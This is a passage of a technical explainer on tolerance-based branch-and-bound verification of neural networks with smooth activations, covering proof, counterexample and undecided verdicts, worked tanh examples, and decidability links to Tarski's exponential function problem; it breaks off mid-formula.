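# Proof, counterexample or undecided: what the verdicts of tolerance-based neural network verification mean for safety

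## Verifying a network by bounding its smallest margin

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, including untested ones. It is needed mainly for safety-critical uses. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, name autonomous driving, robotics and power systems as areas where good performance in tests is not enough. A verification program (verifier) returns a proof that the requirement holds, an input that breaks it, or neither. For networks with smooth activation functions, a run that returns neither can provide precise numerical information, but interpreting it correctly requires some knowledge of what the verifier computes.

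### From a requirement to a number

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get its pre-activation, z, then applies a fixed function called its activation. A widely used activation is ReLU, max(0, z), whose graph is two straight pieces that meet in a corner at zero. Other activations are smooth. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has the same shape between 0 and 1. GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

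A specification consists of an input region and a condition that the network's output must satisfy throughout that region. In the usual example, the network is an image classifier that correctly assigns a given image to class c. The region is the box of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount r, and the condition is that the network assigns every image in the box to class c.

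The network assigns a score to each class and picks the highest, so the condition concerns differences between scores. Write f_c(x) for the score of class c at input x, and define the margin as

m(x) = the smallest value of f_c(x) − f_t(x) over all other classes t.

If the scores are 3.1 for the correct class and 2.4 and −0.5 for the others, the margin is 0.7. A negative margin means that some other class has won. Now let m* be the smallest value of m(x) over the whole box. "The class does not change within this box" has become the inequality m* ≥ 0. (Some authors require a strictly positive margin, so that a tie counts as a violation. The two conventions differ only when m* is exactly zero.)

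*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that robustness, or any other combination of linear conditions on the output, can be checked from the sign of a single minimum. Each condition becomes an extra linear layer that computes by how much the output meets it. The margin is the smallest of these numbers if all the conditions must hold, and the largest if one is enough.

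### What the answers mean

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) define a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound.

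Solver answers can confuse newcomers because the query describes a violation of the property. Many verifiers share a query language, VNN-LIB, which lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the constraints true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. To check the classifier, the user constrains the input to the box and adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as c. If no such input exists, the answer is "unsat" and the property holds. "Sat" means that the property fails, and it comes with an input that shows the failure.

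VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, interprets its specifications this way. Its scoring penalises wrong answers but not missing ones. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and an incorrect result lost 150. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation bore the burden of proof, and the organisers ran its input through the network to check the violation.

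### A lower bound from straight lines

Finding m* exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, and gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Verifiers therefore look for a proven lower bound L and a proven upper bound U, so that L ≤ m* ≤ U. The property holds if L ≥ 0 and fails if U < 0.

The lower bound comes from a relaxation. The verifier replaces each curved activation with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below, over an interval that contains every pre-activation the neuron can receive. Linear functions are easy to minimise, and because the lines enclose the curve, the resulting minimum cannot exceed the network's true smallest margin.

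A network with one tanh neuron is enough to see the mechanism. Let its input x range from 0 to 2, let its output be tanh(x), and require the output to stay at or below 0.2 + 0.7x. The margin is

m(x) = 0.2 + 0.7x − tanh(x).

On this interval tanh bends downward throughout, so every tangent lies above the curve. Since tanh(x) enters the margin with a minus sign, a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on tanh(x). The tangent at the midpoint x = 1 is roughly 0.342 + 0.420x. Substituting it for tanh(x) gives m(x) ≥ −0.142 + 0.280x. This bound is smallest at x = 0, so L = −0.142. The result doesn't settle whether the network is safe, because the true minimum might be negative, or the tangent might be too far from the curve.

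Splitting the interval at x = 1 resolves the doubt. Each half gets its own tangent, which hugs its shorter stretch of curve more closely. The left half now gives a lower bound of 0.045 and the right half 0.085. The smaller of the two holds for the whole region, so L = 0.045 and the requirement is proved. Further halving brings L closer to the true minimum, m* ≈ 0.083:

| Equal pieces | Largest gap between upper and lower line | L |
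| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.342 | −0.142 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.082 |

Each halving of the interval cuts the gap to about a quarter, because the distance from a smooth curve to its chord or tangent shrinks with the square of the interval's width.

Intervals that straddle zero need more care, since tanh bends upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, and a tangent at the midpoint may cut through the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, worked out which upper line encloses the least area. It is the chord if the chord stays above the curve. Otherwise it is the midpoint tangent or, if that also cuts the curve, the tangent that passes through the curve's left endpoint. This last tangent has no closed formula, so their algorithm approaches it step by step from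 the right. Every tangent along the way is a sound upper bound, so stopping early only makes the bound somewhat looser.

In a full network, the verifier repeats this substitution layer by layer, from the margin back to the input. At each neuron it uses the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. Linear layers need no approximation. The result is a linear function of the input that is at or below the margin everywhere in the box. To minimize this function, the verifier sets each input coordinate to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. This method is known as CROWN, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) shows that it works for any activation that can be bounded by two lines.

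The lines can be chosen in more than one way. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) implements a later version of the method, which tunes their slopes by gradient descent to raise L. Tuning would be enough for the one-neuron example, since the tangent of slope 0.7 gives L = m*. With thousands of neurons, the lines have to be tuned together over the same region, and L usually stays somewhat below m*.

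### An upper bound from any input

Computing the upper bound U takes one evaluation of the network, at any input x in the region, and no relaxation. The smallest margin on the region is at most the margin at x, so U = m(x) is a valid upper bound. In the example, x = 0.5 gives U = 0.088. The lower bound after one split is 0.045, so m* is between 0.045 and 0.088.

Any input gives a valid U, but gradient descent can help find one that gives a lower U, even though it proves nothing about the global minimum. If it reaches an input with a negative margin, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier, runs such a search before it splits anything. In a comparison on networks that classify handwritten digits, VeriNet found each of its counterexamples in under a second, while Neurify, an earlier verifier, hit its one-hour limit on several of the same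 cases. A failed search cannot contribute to a proof of safety, which has to rely on L.

Branch-and-bound combines the two bounds. The verifier splits the problem into parts, computes a lower bound for each, discards the parts whose bound shows they are safe, and splits the others again. It can split either the input box or the pre-activation interval of a chosen neuron. Splitting the box works well when the network has few inputs, but Bunel and colleagues found it often inadequate for large networks, which have many more neurons than input coordinates to split on.

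### Why ReLU searches can end exactly

A single split of a ReLU neuron's pre-activation interval at zero removes all relaxation error at that neuron, because the neuron outputs zero on one side and passes z through unchanged on the other, and both functions are linear. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that once the search has fixed the side for every ReLU, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. The property is then easy to check.

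Bunel and colleagues use a small network that shows this happening. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and its output is

y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

The requirement is that y stay above −5, so the margin is y + 5. Bounding each ReLU separately by its largest possible value, 4, gives y ≥ −8 and therefore a lower bound on the margin of L = −3. Because L is negative, it does not settle whether the requirement holds. Splitting the inputs by the sign of x₁ + x₂ gives an exact answer. y equals −(x₁ + x₂) where the sum is nonnegative and x₁ + x₂ where it is negative. The minimum is −4 in both cases, so the smallest margin is m* = 1.

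The same argument covers any ReLU network. With N neurons there are at most 2^N combinations of sides, so a search through all of them must finish. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove completeness for VeriNet in this way. This guarantees an answer in principle, but 2^N is enormous for networks of practical size, so the search can run out of time. Given an hour for each case, VeriNet left 37 of 50 cases undecided at one of the larger box sizes on an image classifier with 56,384 ReLU neurons.

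Splitting has no such end point for a smooth activation. Tanh is curved on every interval, however short, so a gap remains between the lines that enclose it. Enough splits can bring L as close to m* as desired, but in general no finite number makes the two equal. Henriksen and Lomuscio accordingly describe VeriNet as "complete for ReLU networks and sound for other activation functions". Whether any algorithm could be complete for networks with smooth activations is a question of decidability.

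Splitting still helps a great deal. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents GenBaB, a general framework for splitting that handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, and operations such as the multiplications inside transformers. ReLU has one sensible split point, at zero, but for a general curve the verifier has to choose, and the middle of the interval can be a poor choice. GenBaB computes good split points in advance by minimising the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides of the split, and stores them in a table. For example, it splits a sine activation on the interval from −2 to 3 at 1.52 rather than at the midpoint, 0.5.

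Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small-image classifiers, letting each pixel value vary by up to 1/255 and allowing five minutes per case. They removed cases that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could refute, and kept 100 harder ones for each network. For networks with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of proofs from 28 to 58 with sigmoid, from 25 to 49 with tanh, from 44 to 82 with GELU and from 4 to 60 with sine. Some other networks gained less. With six layers of 100 tanh neurons, proofs rose only from 6 to 10.

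GenBaB keeps splitting the problem until every part is settled or time runs out. A search that tracks an upper bound U on the smallest margin m*, as well as a lower bound L, can also stop once U − L is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The sign of m* may still be unknown when it does.

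## Proof, counterexample or undecided: the stopping rule

A branch-and-bound search with a tolerance can end with a proof, a counterexample, or an interval at most ε wide that contains zero and is proven to contain m*. The first two results are always correct.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of parts of the problem, starting with the whole region as the only part. Each later part is either a smaller input box or the original box with an added restriction on some neuron's pre-activation. For each part, the verifier stores a proven lower bound on the margin inside it. L is the lowest bound on the list, and U is the smallest margin the verifier has computed so far at any actual input.

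1. For each new part, compute a lower bound and evaluate the network at some input, for example the midpoint of the box.
2. If any evaluated input has m(x) < 0, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
3. Drop every part whose lower bound is at least 0. If the list is now empty, stop and return a proof.
4. If U − L ≤ ε, stop and return "undecided", together with L and U.
5. Otherwise choose a part, split it, put the pieces on the list and go back to step 1.

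Step 4 does not need to check that L < 0 ≤ U, because step 2 would have ended the search if U were negative, and step 3 has just removed every part with a nonnegative bound.

This is a variant of a loop that Bunel and colleagues use to compute the minimum itself. Their general version starts with U at infinity and drops a part only when its lower bound exceeds U, because such a part cannot contain the minimum. It stops when U and L are within ε of each other, wherever the minimum lies. To settle only the sign, they start U at zero, so the loop drops a part as soon as its lower bound is positive. Their networks are piecewise linear, but an earlier version of the work, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), points out that the loop does not depend on this. Only the bounding and splitting steps have to change for a smooth activation.

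### Why the verdicts are correct

If the list is empty, the property is proved. Splitting never loses any of the region, so every input x lies in some part that the verifier dropped. That part had a lower bound of at least 0, so m(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose instead that the verifier returns an input with m(x) < 0. The input is in the region and it breaks the requirement, so the property fails. Neither argument mentions ε. The tolerance affects how long the verifier searches and has no influence on whether a proof or a counterexample is right. (Both arguments assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.)

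In the undecided case, L ≤ m* still holds even though L covers only the parts on the list, because L is negative and the margin is nonnegative on all the parts that the verifier dropped. Combining L ≤ m* ≤ U with U − L ≤ ε and L < 0 ≤ U gives

m* ≥ L ≥ U − ε ≥ −ε, and m* ≤ U ≤ L + ε < ε.

So −ε ≤ m* < ε. If the property fails, it fails by at most ε, and if it holds, some input comes within ε of breaking it. L and U usually locate m* more precisely, since the interval between them is at most half as wide as the one from −ε to ε.

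A minimum within ε of zero does not always lead to an undecided verdict. Before the gap closes to ε, the verifier may find a counterexample by evaluating an input with a slightly negative margin, or it may compute a bound tight enough to prove the property.

### A network with two tanh neurons

A small network can produce all three verdicts. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden tanh neurons with pre-activations 2x and x. The output adds the first neuron, subtracts the second and adds a constant b. The requirement is that the output never be negative, so the margin is the output itself:

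m(x) = b + tanh(2x) − tanh(x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact minimum for comparison, m* = b − 0.300283 at x ≈ −0.5306. Changing b moves the whole curve up or down, so b controls how close the network is to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The verifier doesn't know this formula for m* and has to work with boxes. Both pre-activations are multiples of x, so splitting either neuron's interval amounts to splitting the interval of x. On a box from l to u, tanh(2x) is at least tanh(2l) and tanh(x) is at most tanh(u), because tanh always increases. This gives the lower bound

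b + tanh(2l) − tanh(u).

The bound is crude because it evaluates the first neuron at the left end of the box and the second at the right end. Near the minimum, both terms have slope 0.764, so in a box of width w the two errors add up to about 0.76w, wherever in the box the minimum lies.

Let ε = 0.001, and suppose that in each round the verifier halves every box still on the list and evaluates the midpoint of each new box.

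With b = 0.31, the minimum is 0.0097, so the network is safe. The lower bound for the whole region is −1.416. The lowest bound rises with each round but is still −0.0023 after seven rounds. In the eighth round, the boxes are 1/128 wide and every remaining bound is at least 0.0037, so the list empties. The verifier has bounded 73 boxes. Covering the region with boxes of the final width would have taken 256, but the verifier needed fewer because it discarded large parts of the region far from the minimum in earlier rounds.

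This proof shows that the margin is never negative but gives very little information about its size. In the seventh round the verifier dropped the box between −0.578 and −0.5625 with a lower bound of 0.000016. That is the smallest bound of any dropped box, so the run establishes only that m* ≥ 0.000016, while the true minimum is 0.0097. Bunel and colleagues' version for computing the minimum would have kept splitting such boxes until it had found the value to within ε.

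With b = 0.29, the minimum margin is −0.0103. The midpoint of the whole region, x = 0, has margin 0.29. After halving the region once, the verifier evaluates x = −0.5, finds a margin of −0.0095 and stops. L is then −0.674, far below the true minimum, but this doesn't affect the verdict.

Evaluating single inputs finds a violation much sooner here. The short branch-and-bound algorithm that Boetius and colleagues use to introduce the method reports a violation only when an upper bound over a whole box is negative, which means that every input in the box is a counterexample. With the same interval arithmetic, that algorithm would have needed eight rounds to report a violation.

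With b = 0.3003 the network is safe by a hair, with m* ≈ 0.000017.

| Rounds of halving | Box width | L | U | U − L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −1.42532 | 0.30030 | 1.72562 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.66373 | 0.00082 | 0.66455 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.21638 | 0.00082 | 0.21720 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | −0.04972 | 0.00002 | 0.04974 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | −0.00597 | 0.00002 | 0.00599 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | −0.00148 | 0.00002 | 0.00149 |
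| 11 | 0.0010 | −0.00073 | 0.00002 | 0.00075 |

By the fifth round the verifier has evaluated x = −0.53125, almost exactly at the minimum, and U barely improves after that. The remaining rounds raise L. After 11 rounds the gap is below 0.001 and L is still negative, so the verdict is undecided. The verifier has proved that m* lies between −0.00073 and 0.00002. The list still holds about 60 boxes, which together cover the stretch from −0.56 to −0.50. Any violation must be in that stretch, which is 3% of the region.

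If the verifier ignored the tolerance and continued, L would rise from −0.000006 after 16 rounds to 0.000005 after 17, and the verdict would be a proof. "Undecided" therefore describes where the search stopped and doesn't mean that anything about this network is undecidable. With ε = 0.0001 the search still ends undecided, after 14 rounds, but with ε = 0.00001 it reaches the proof.

Whether the verdict is undecided depends on the verifier as well as the network. For b = 0.3010 the minimum is 0.00072, and after 11 rounds L is −0.00003, so the verdict is undecided. For b = 0.3012 the minimum is 0.00092, which is also less than ε, but after 11 rounds L is 0.00017, so the verdict is proof. A minimum slightly below zero can also get a definite verdict. For b = 0.3 the minimum is −0.00028, and the verifier finds a counterexample in the fifth round because x = −0.53125 happens to be one of its midpoints.

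### Whether the search always stops

Whether the search always ends in one of the three verdicts depends on the bounds. Boetius and colleagues call a bounding method convergent if the upper and lower bounds it computes for a box approach each other as the box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic on the tanh network has this property.

Convergence guarantees that the search stops if ε is positive and the verifier always splits the box with the lowest bound. That box's bound is L, and U is at most the margin at the input evaluated in the box. So U − L is at most that margin minus that bound, which falls below ε once the box is small enough, and the search then stops. The verifier therefore never splits a box below a certain size, and the region contains only finitely many boxes above that size. In the example, the midpoint's margin exceeds the box's bound by at most 1.5w, since tanh(2x)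 can rise by at most w over half the box and tanh(x) by at most w/2 over the other half. The search must therefore stop by the twelfth round, when w is below 0.001/1.5.

This argument depends on splitting the part with the lowest bound, because L is that bound and splitting any other part does not change it. A depth-first search, which keeps splitting pieces of the part it split last, may spend a long time on one corner of the region while L stays at the bound of a large part it has not yet split.

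Even a finite number of splits can be too many to process in practice. Halving an interval ten times gives 1,024 pieces, and doing the same to each side of a ten-dimensional box gives about 10³⁰. Good bounds let the verifier discard most of these early, but on a network with hundreds of inputs it often reaches its time limit while the gap between L and U is still wide. The result is a timeout, a fourth outcome that is not part of the stopping rule. L and U are still valid, but U − L may be many times larger than ε, so a timeout does not mean that m* is near zero.

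On a digit classifier with nine layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, for example, Shi and colleagues proved the same 62 of 100 cases with GenBaB's splitting on or off. An attack had found counterexamples for 8 of the others, leaving 30 undecided. They explain that the bounds on the unproved cases were probably too loose to begin with, possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness. Adding a tolerance of 0.001 to such a run would probably not change the outcome.

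Complexity theory also gives a reason to stop short of an exact answer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that exact verification is ∃R-hard for several smooth activations, including arctan and the Gaussian curve, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A robust variant of the problem, which gives up exactness, is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, as is verification of ReLU networks.

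### Raising L faster

The example used a deliberately simple interval bound. The straight-line relaxations from the previous section give much tighter bounds because their error shrinks with the square of the box width. Near the minimum, x is negative, so the tangent at the midpoint is a valid lower bound for tanh(2x), and the chord is a valid upper bound for tanh(x).

With these lines and b = 0.3003, the search stops undecided after five rounds, compared with 11 for interval arithmetic, and L is −0.00048. If it continues, it reaches the proof after nine rounds instead of 17. The bound's error is about 0.3w² when the minimum is in the worst position within a box of width w. At a width of 1/256, the error is 0.000005, compared with 0.003 for the interval bound.

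The better relaxation changes how quickly the verifier reaches a verdict and sometimes changes the verdict itself. With b = 0.3010 and the same ε, the verifier ended undecided using interval arithmetic. Using the tangents and chords, it gets a minimum bound of about 0.0002 in the fifth round, so the list empties and it returns a proof.

In a network with many neurons, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. The example doesn't show this choice because both neurons depend on x alone. Trying every possible split in full would take too much computation, so GenBaB estimates the improvement from each one. During the first pass it stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input. A trial split changes only the relaxations of the nonlinear operations that directly use the neuron's value. GenBaB therefore starts from those operations, reusing stored bounds instead of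 working back from the final output, and then goes from the neuron directly to the input. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the choice on a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons. A version that adapted an older ReLU rule and always split in the middle proved 9 of 100 hard cases. The new rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and better split points added 4 more.

### Lowering U safely

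Midpoints worked well in one dimension. In larger regions, their margins are usually far above the minimum, so U stays high. This delays finding a counterexample, if one exists. It also delays the undecided verdict, because the gap between U and L can only shrink to ε when both bounds are close to the minimum. For example, a run with L = −0.0005 cannot stop yet if the lowest margin it has found is 0.2.

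Optimisation solvers can find better inputs, but the formulation matters. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) contrasts two formulations. In the reduced-space formulation, the solver varies only the network's inputs and computes everything else from them. In the full-space formulation, it treats every neuron's output as a separate variable and adds the network's equations as constraints.

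Any objective value from the reduced-space form is the true value at some input. Values from the full-space form are only approximate, because numerical solvers satisfy equations up to a small tolerance and some methods deliberately soften the equations to make the problem easier. A ReLU with pre-activation z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. If the solver accepts any product up to 10⁻⁸, then at z = 0 it accepts y = 10⁻⁴ although the true output is 0, an error 10,000 times the tolerance. Later layers can amplify that error, and the solver may report a negative margin that the network does not produce at any input.

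To fix this, the verifier keeps only the input from the solver's solution, checks that it is in the region, and uses the network's actual margin on that input as U. This takes only one evaluation of the network. If the margin is negative, the counterexample is real, regardless of how the solver found it. Otherwise, the margin is still a valid upper bound, and often a good one.

### Tolerances that mean something else

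Schweidtmann and Mitsos searched for the best operating point of chemical processes modelled by tanh networks, rather than verifying the networks, but their algorithm is similar to the one above. It computes L from relaxations and U from a local solver, picks the box with the lowest bound and splits it along its longest edge, and stops when the gap falls below an absolute tolerance.

In one test they trained a network with 47 hidden neurons to imitate a two-dimensional function with several valleys, then searched for the network's minimum with a tolerance of 0.0001. They saw no point in a finer tolerance, because the network's error in imitating the function was larger than that. The search returned −6.563, while the true minimum of the original function is −6.551. (The reduced-space form had two variables instead of 101 and ran more than 190 times faster with their solver.) For a designer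 who wants a low value, a result within 0.0001 of the network's minimum is good enough. The same tolerance leaves a question undecided only when the question is whether a value is positive or negative and the final interval includes zero.

A verifier that can only answer safe or unsafe must choose one even when its tolerance leaves the result uncertain. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, present DeepGO, an early tool that applies a tolerance to networks with sigmoid and tanh layers. It brackets the smallest and largest values of a function of the outputs and stops when each bracket is narrower than ε. It then decides between safe and unsafe by the sign of the computed worst case. They give the error bound of that decision as 2ε. Under the three-verdict rule, a proof carries no such error, because the verifier returns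 undecided whenever the error could change the answer.

DeepGO also gets its lower bounds differently. It uses a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that the margin never changes by more than K times the distance moved. If the verifier has evaluated both ends of an interval from l to u, the margin in between cannot fall below

(m(l) + m(u))/2 − K(u − l)/2.

This does not require relaxing individual neurons, and the only difficulty is choosing K. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weights gives a valid but often large K. For the two-neuron example it gives √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16, while the steepest slope of m is 1. A constant three times too large makes the bound about three times too pessimistic, so Ruan and colleagues propose estimating K during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a factor η greater than 1.

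They argue that this does not compromise convergence, since with enough points the estimate exceeds the true constant. But that holds only in the limit, and a proof verdict requires L to be a proven bound at every step until the verifier stops, so an estimated constant is not enough. At the start of the example, with only the two ends of the region evaluated, the observed slope is 0.202. With η = 1.1 the estimate is K = 0.223, and the formula returns b − 0.223 as a lower bound on a minimum of b − 0.300. For b = 0.29 the algorithm above would receive L = 0.067, drop the whole region and return a proof for an unsafe network. With K = 1 the formula gives b − 1, which is valid and tighter than the b − 1.726 of interval arithmetic.

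*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* presents JET, a solver that Tsao and Talbot designed to guard against rounding error. JET applies its tolerance to the size of the box. It searches depth-first, halving the widest input interval and testing the midpoint of each box for a counterexample. When a box is no wider than 10⁻⁶ and JET can neither rule it out nor find a violation at its midpoint, it sets the box aside. If the search ends with boxes set aside and no counterexample found, JET returns "unknown", and Tsao and Talbot advise running it again with a smaller width.

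This suits a depth-first search, which has no useful L until late in the run. However, "unknown" does not directly show how close m* is to zero. Working that out requires knowing how far the lower bound can fall below the midpoint's margin in a box of the given width. In the two-neuron example this gap is at most 1.5 times the width, so boxes of width 10⁻⁶ would place m* within 0.0000015 of zero. In a deep network each layer can enlarge the gap by a factor that depends on its weights, and a tiny input box may leave a wide range at the output. Storing the lower bound of each box set aside, and the smallest midpoint margin, would restore the missing information.

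JET's first tests do not show how often this would matter. Tsao and Talbot ran it on nine small ReLU problems with a limit of five minutes each. It found counterexamples for two and timed out on the other seven, so the width tolerance never decided a result. They expect the method to extend to tanh and sigmoid by putting those functions directly into the constraints, but they report no tests on smooth networks.

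## Why the undecided verdict cannot always be removed

Running the verifier again with a small enough tolerance ε resolves an undecided verdict, provided the minimum margin m* is not exactly zero. An undecided verdict implies −ε ≤ m* < ε, so a run with ε below |m*| must end in a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that divides ε by ten after every undecided run therefore reaches an answer after finitely many runs, given enough time.

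The number of runs needed depends on |m*|, which nobody knows beforehand. After an undecided run with ε = 0.001, m* might be 0.0005, in which case the next run would settle the question, or it might be 10⁻³⁰, which would take many more runs. If m* is exactly zero, no tolerance is small enough to guarantee an answer. The verifier may still find a proof if its bounds happen to be exact at the right place, but otherwise the series of runs never ends.

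The two-neuron network of the previous section does not have a zero margin for any rational b, because its minimum is zero only at b = √((5√5 − 11)/2) ≈ 0.300283, which is irrational. A small change to the example produces a zero margin.

### A margin of exactly zero

Leave out the constant b and let the input range from 0 to 1. The margin is

m(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x).

For x ≥ 0, 2x is at least x and tanh is increasing, so the margin is never negative. It equals zero at x = 0, so m* = 0 and the property holds.

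Interval splitting never finds a proof. On the box from 0 to w, the interval bound from the previous section is tanh(0) − tanh(w) = −tanh(w), which is negative for every positive w. When the verifier halves the box, the right half runs from w/2 to w and has the lower bound tanh(w) − tanh(w) = 0, so the verifier drops it. After every round, only the box that touches zero remains on the list. The search stops undecided after 11 rounds with ε = 0.001, 21 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 31 with ε = 10⁻⁹.

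Evaluating the network at x = 0 does not help. It gives U = 0, which is the exact minimum, but a margin of zero meets the requirement and L is still negative. (Under the stricter convention, where a tie counts as a violation, x = 0 would be a counterexample. Finding it depends on the minimum lying at an input that the verifier can try exactly.)

Straight-line relaxations give tighter bounds here, but they prove the property only with the right line. Near zero, the verifier needs a line that bounds tanh(x) from above. The tangent at the midpoint of the box passes slightly above the curve at x = 0, which leaves a lower bound of about −w³/12. As w shrinks, this bound approaches zero much faster than −tanh(w), but it stays negative. The tangent at x = 0 touches the curve exactly where the margin is smallest, and with it the verifier proves the property after a single split. Any other tangent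 leaves L negative, so a verifier that tunes its lines has to find exactly this one.

Trained networks are unlikely to have a minimum margin of exactly zero by accident, but some specifications force it. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) describes how to check whether two networks always agree by querying one combined network. Suppose an engineer replaces tanh(x) with 2σ(2x) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, and wants to confirm that the outputs have not changed. The two expressions are equal for every x, so the natural margin, minus the absolute difference between the outputs, is zero everywhere. On a box from l to u, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound tanh(l) − tanh(u), which is negative on every box, so the verifier never discards a box and its list doubles in every round.

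### How fine a partition has to be

When m* is not zero, we can calculate how much refinement is enough, in terms of |m*|. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method called Step-Envelope. The method was designed for Ising machines, special hardware that searches over combinations of binary variables, but the calculation does not depend on the hardware.

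The method cuts each neuron's pre-activation range into segments no wider than Δ. On each segment, it replaces the activation with two constants, its smallest and largest values there, so the curve lies between two step functions. Interval arithmetic carries these values through the layers and gives lower and upper bounds on the margin at every input. The verifier then minimises each bound over the whole region, and m* lies between the two minima.

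Li and colleagues prove that each of the two results is within CΔ of m*, so the bracket is at most 2CΔ wide. (They treat one competing class at a time, so m* here is the smallest margin against that class.) C is a constant that depends on the network:

C = 2 × the sum, over all layers l, of M_l × (the product of M_r‖W_r‖ over all later layers r).

M_l is the steepest slope of the activations in layer l over the values they can receive. ‖W_r‖ is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights entering any one neuron in layer r. A staircase with steps of width Δ differs from the curve in layer l by at most M_l × Δ, and each later layer r can multiply that error by up to M_r‖W_r‖. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the margin is the difference between two scores, each with its own error.

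If m* is not zero and Δ < |m*|/(2C), the bracket is narrower than |m*|. Since it contains m*, it cannot reach zero, so its two ends have the same sign and the verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample.

The network with two tanh neurons shows how fine a partition this condition can require. It has one layer with slopes of at most 1, so C = 2. With b = 0.3003, where m* is about 0.000017, Δ must be below roughly 0.0000042. The first neuron's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, which makes about 950,000 segments, whereas Li and colleagues call a partition with 16 or more segments fine-grained. Their encoding numbers the segments in binary, so even 950,000 would take only 20 binary variables, although the solver still has to search over them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a coarser partition may also succeed.

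Depth makes the requirement much stricter. For four layers with slopes of at most 1 and weight totals of 10 (for example, 100 incoming weights of size 0.1), C = 2 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) = 2,222. With a comfortable margin of 0.01, Δ would have to be below about 0.000002.

The verifier can compute C from the weights, but the condition also depends on |m*|, which is unknown. Given a positive lower bound on |m*|, it could choose Δ in advance. Otherwise it has to try a value of Δ and refine the partition if the resulting bracket contains zero. A failed attempt still shows that |m*| ≤ 2CΔ, because the bracket contains both zero and m*. If m* = 0, the condition becomes Δ < 0, which no partition satisfies.

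The guarantee also assumes that the verifier minimises both bounds exactly. Li and colleagues warn that heuristic solvers may return a value above the minimum. This is harmless for the upper bound, but a value above the true minimum of the lower staircase is not a valid lower bound L.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Refinement is only one strategy. Another algorithm might settle every case, including m* = 0, but whether one exists is closely tied to an old question in logic.

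In 1951 the logician Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if statements may also use the exponential function, as in "for all x, eˣ ≥ 1 + x". This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, is still open.

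Some smooth networks need only the algorithm that Tarski already had. Isac and colleagues list among the known results that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer. The zero-margin example shows why this is plausible. Write u for e²ˣ. Then tanh(x) is (u − 1)/(u + 1) and tanh(2x) is (u² − 1)/(u² + 1), and the margin becomes

m = 2u(u − 1) / ((u² + 1)(u + 1)).

Since x ≥ 0 means u ≥ 1, this is never negative. Writing the exponentials in terms of u leaves a question about polynomials. This substitution no longer works with a second hidden layer, because tanh then acts on sums of other tanh values, which puts fractions of exponentials into the exponent.

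Isac and colleagues consider networks of any depth that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation defined as ln(1 + max(0, z)). They prove that a single algorithm can decide every verification query for these networks if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer.

One direction is a translation of networks into formulas. *Verisig* (2018) had already used the idea for sigmoid networks. The equation y = σ(z) becomes

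y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ,

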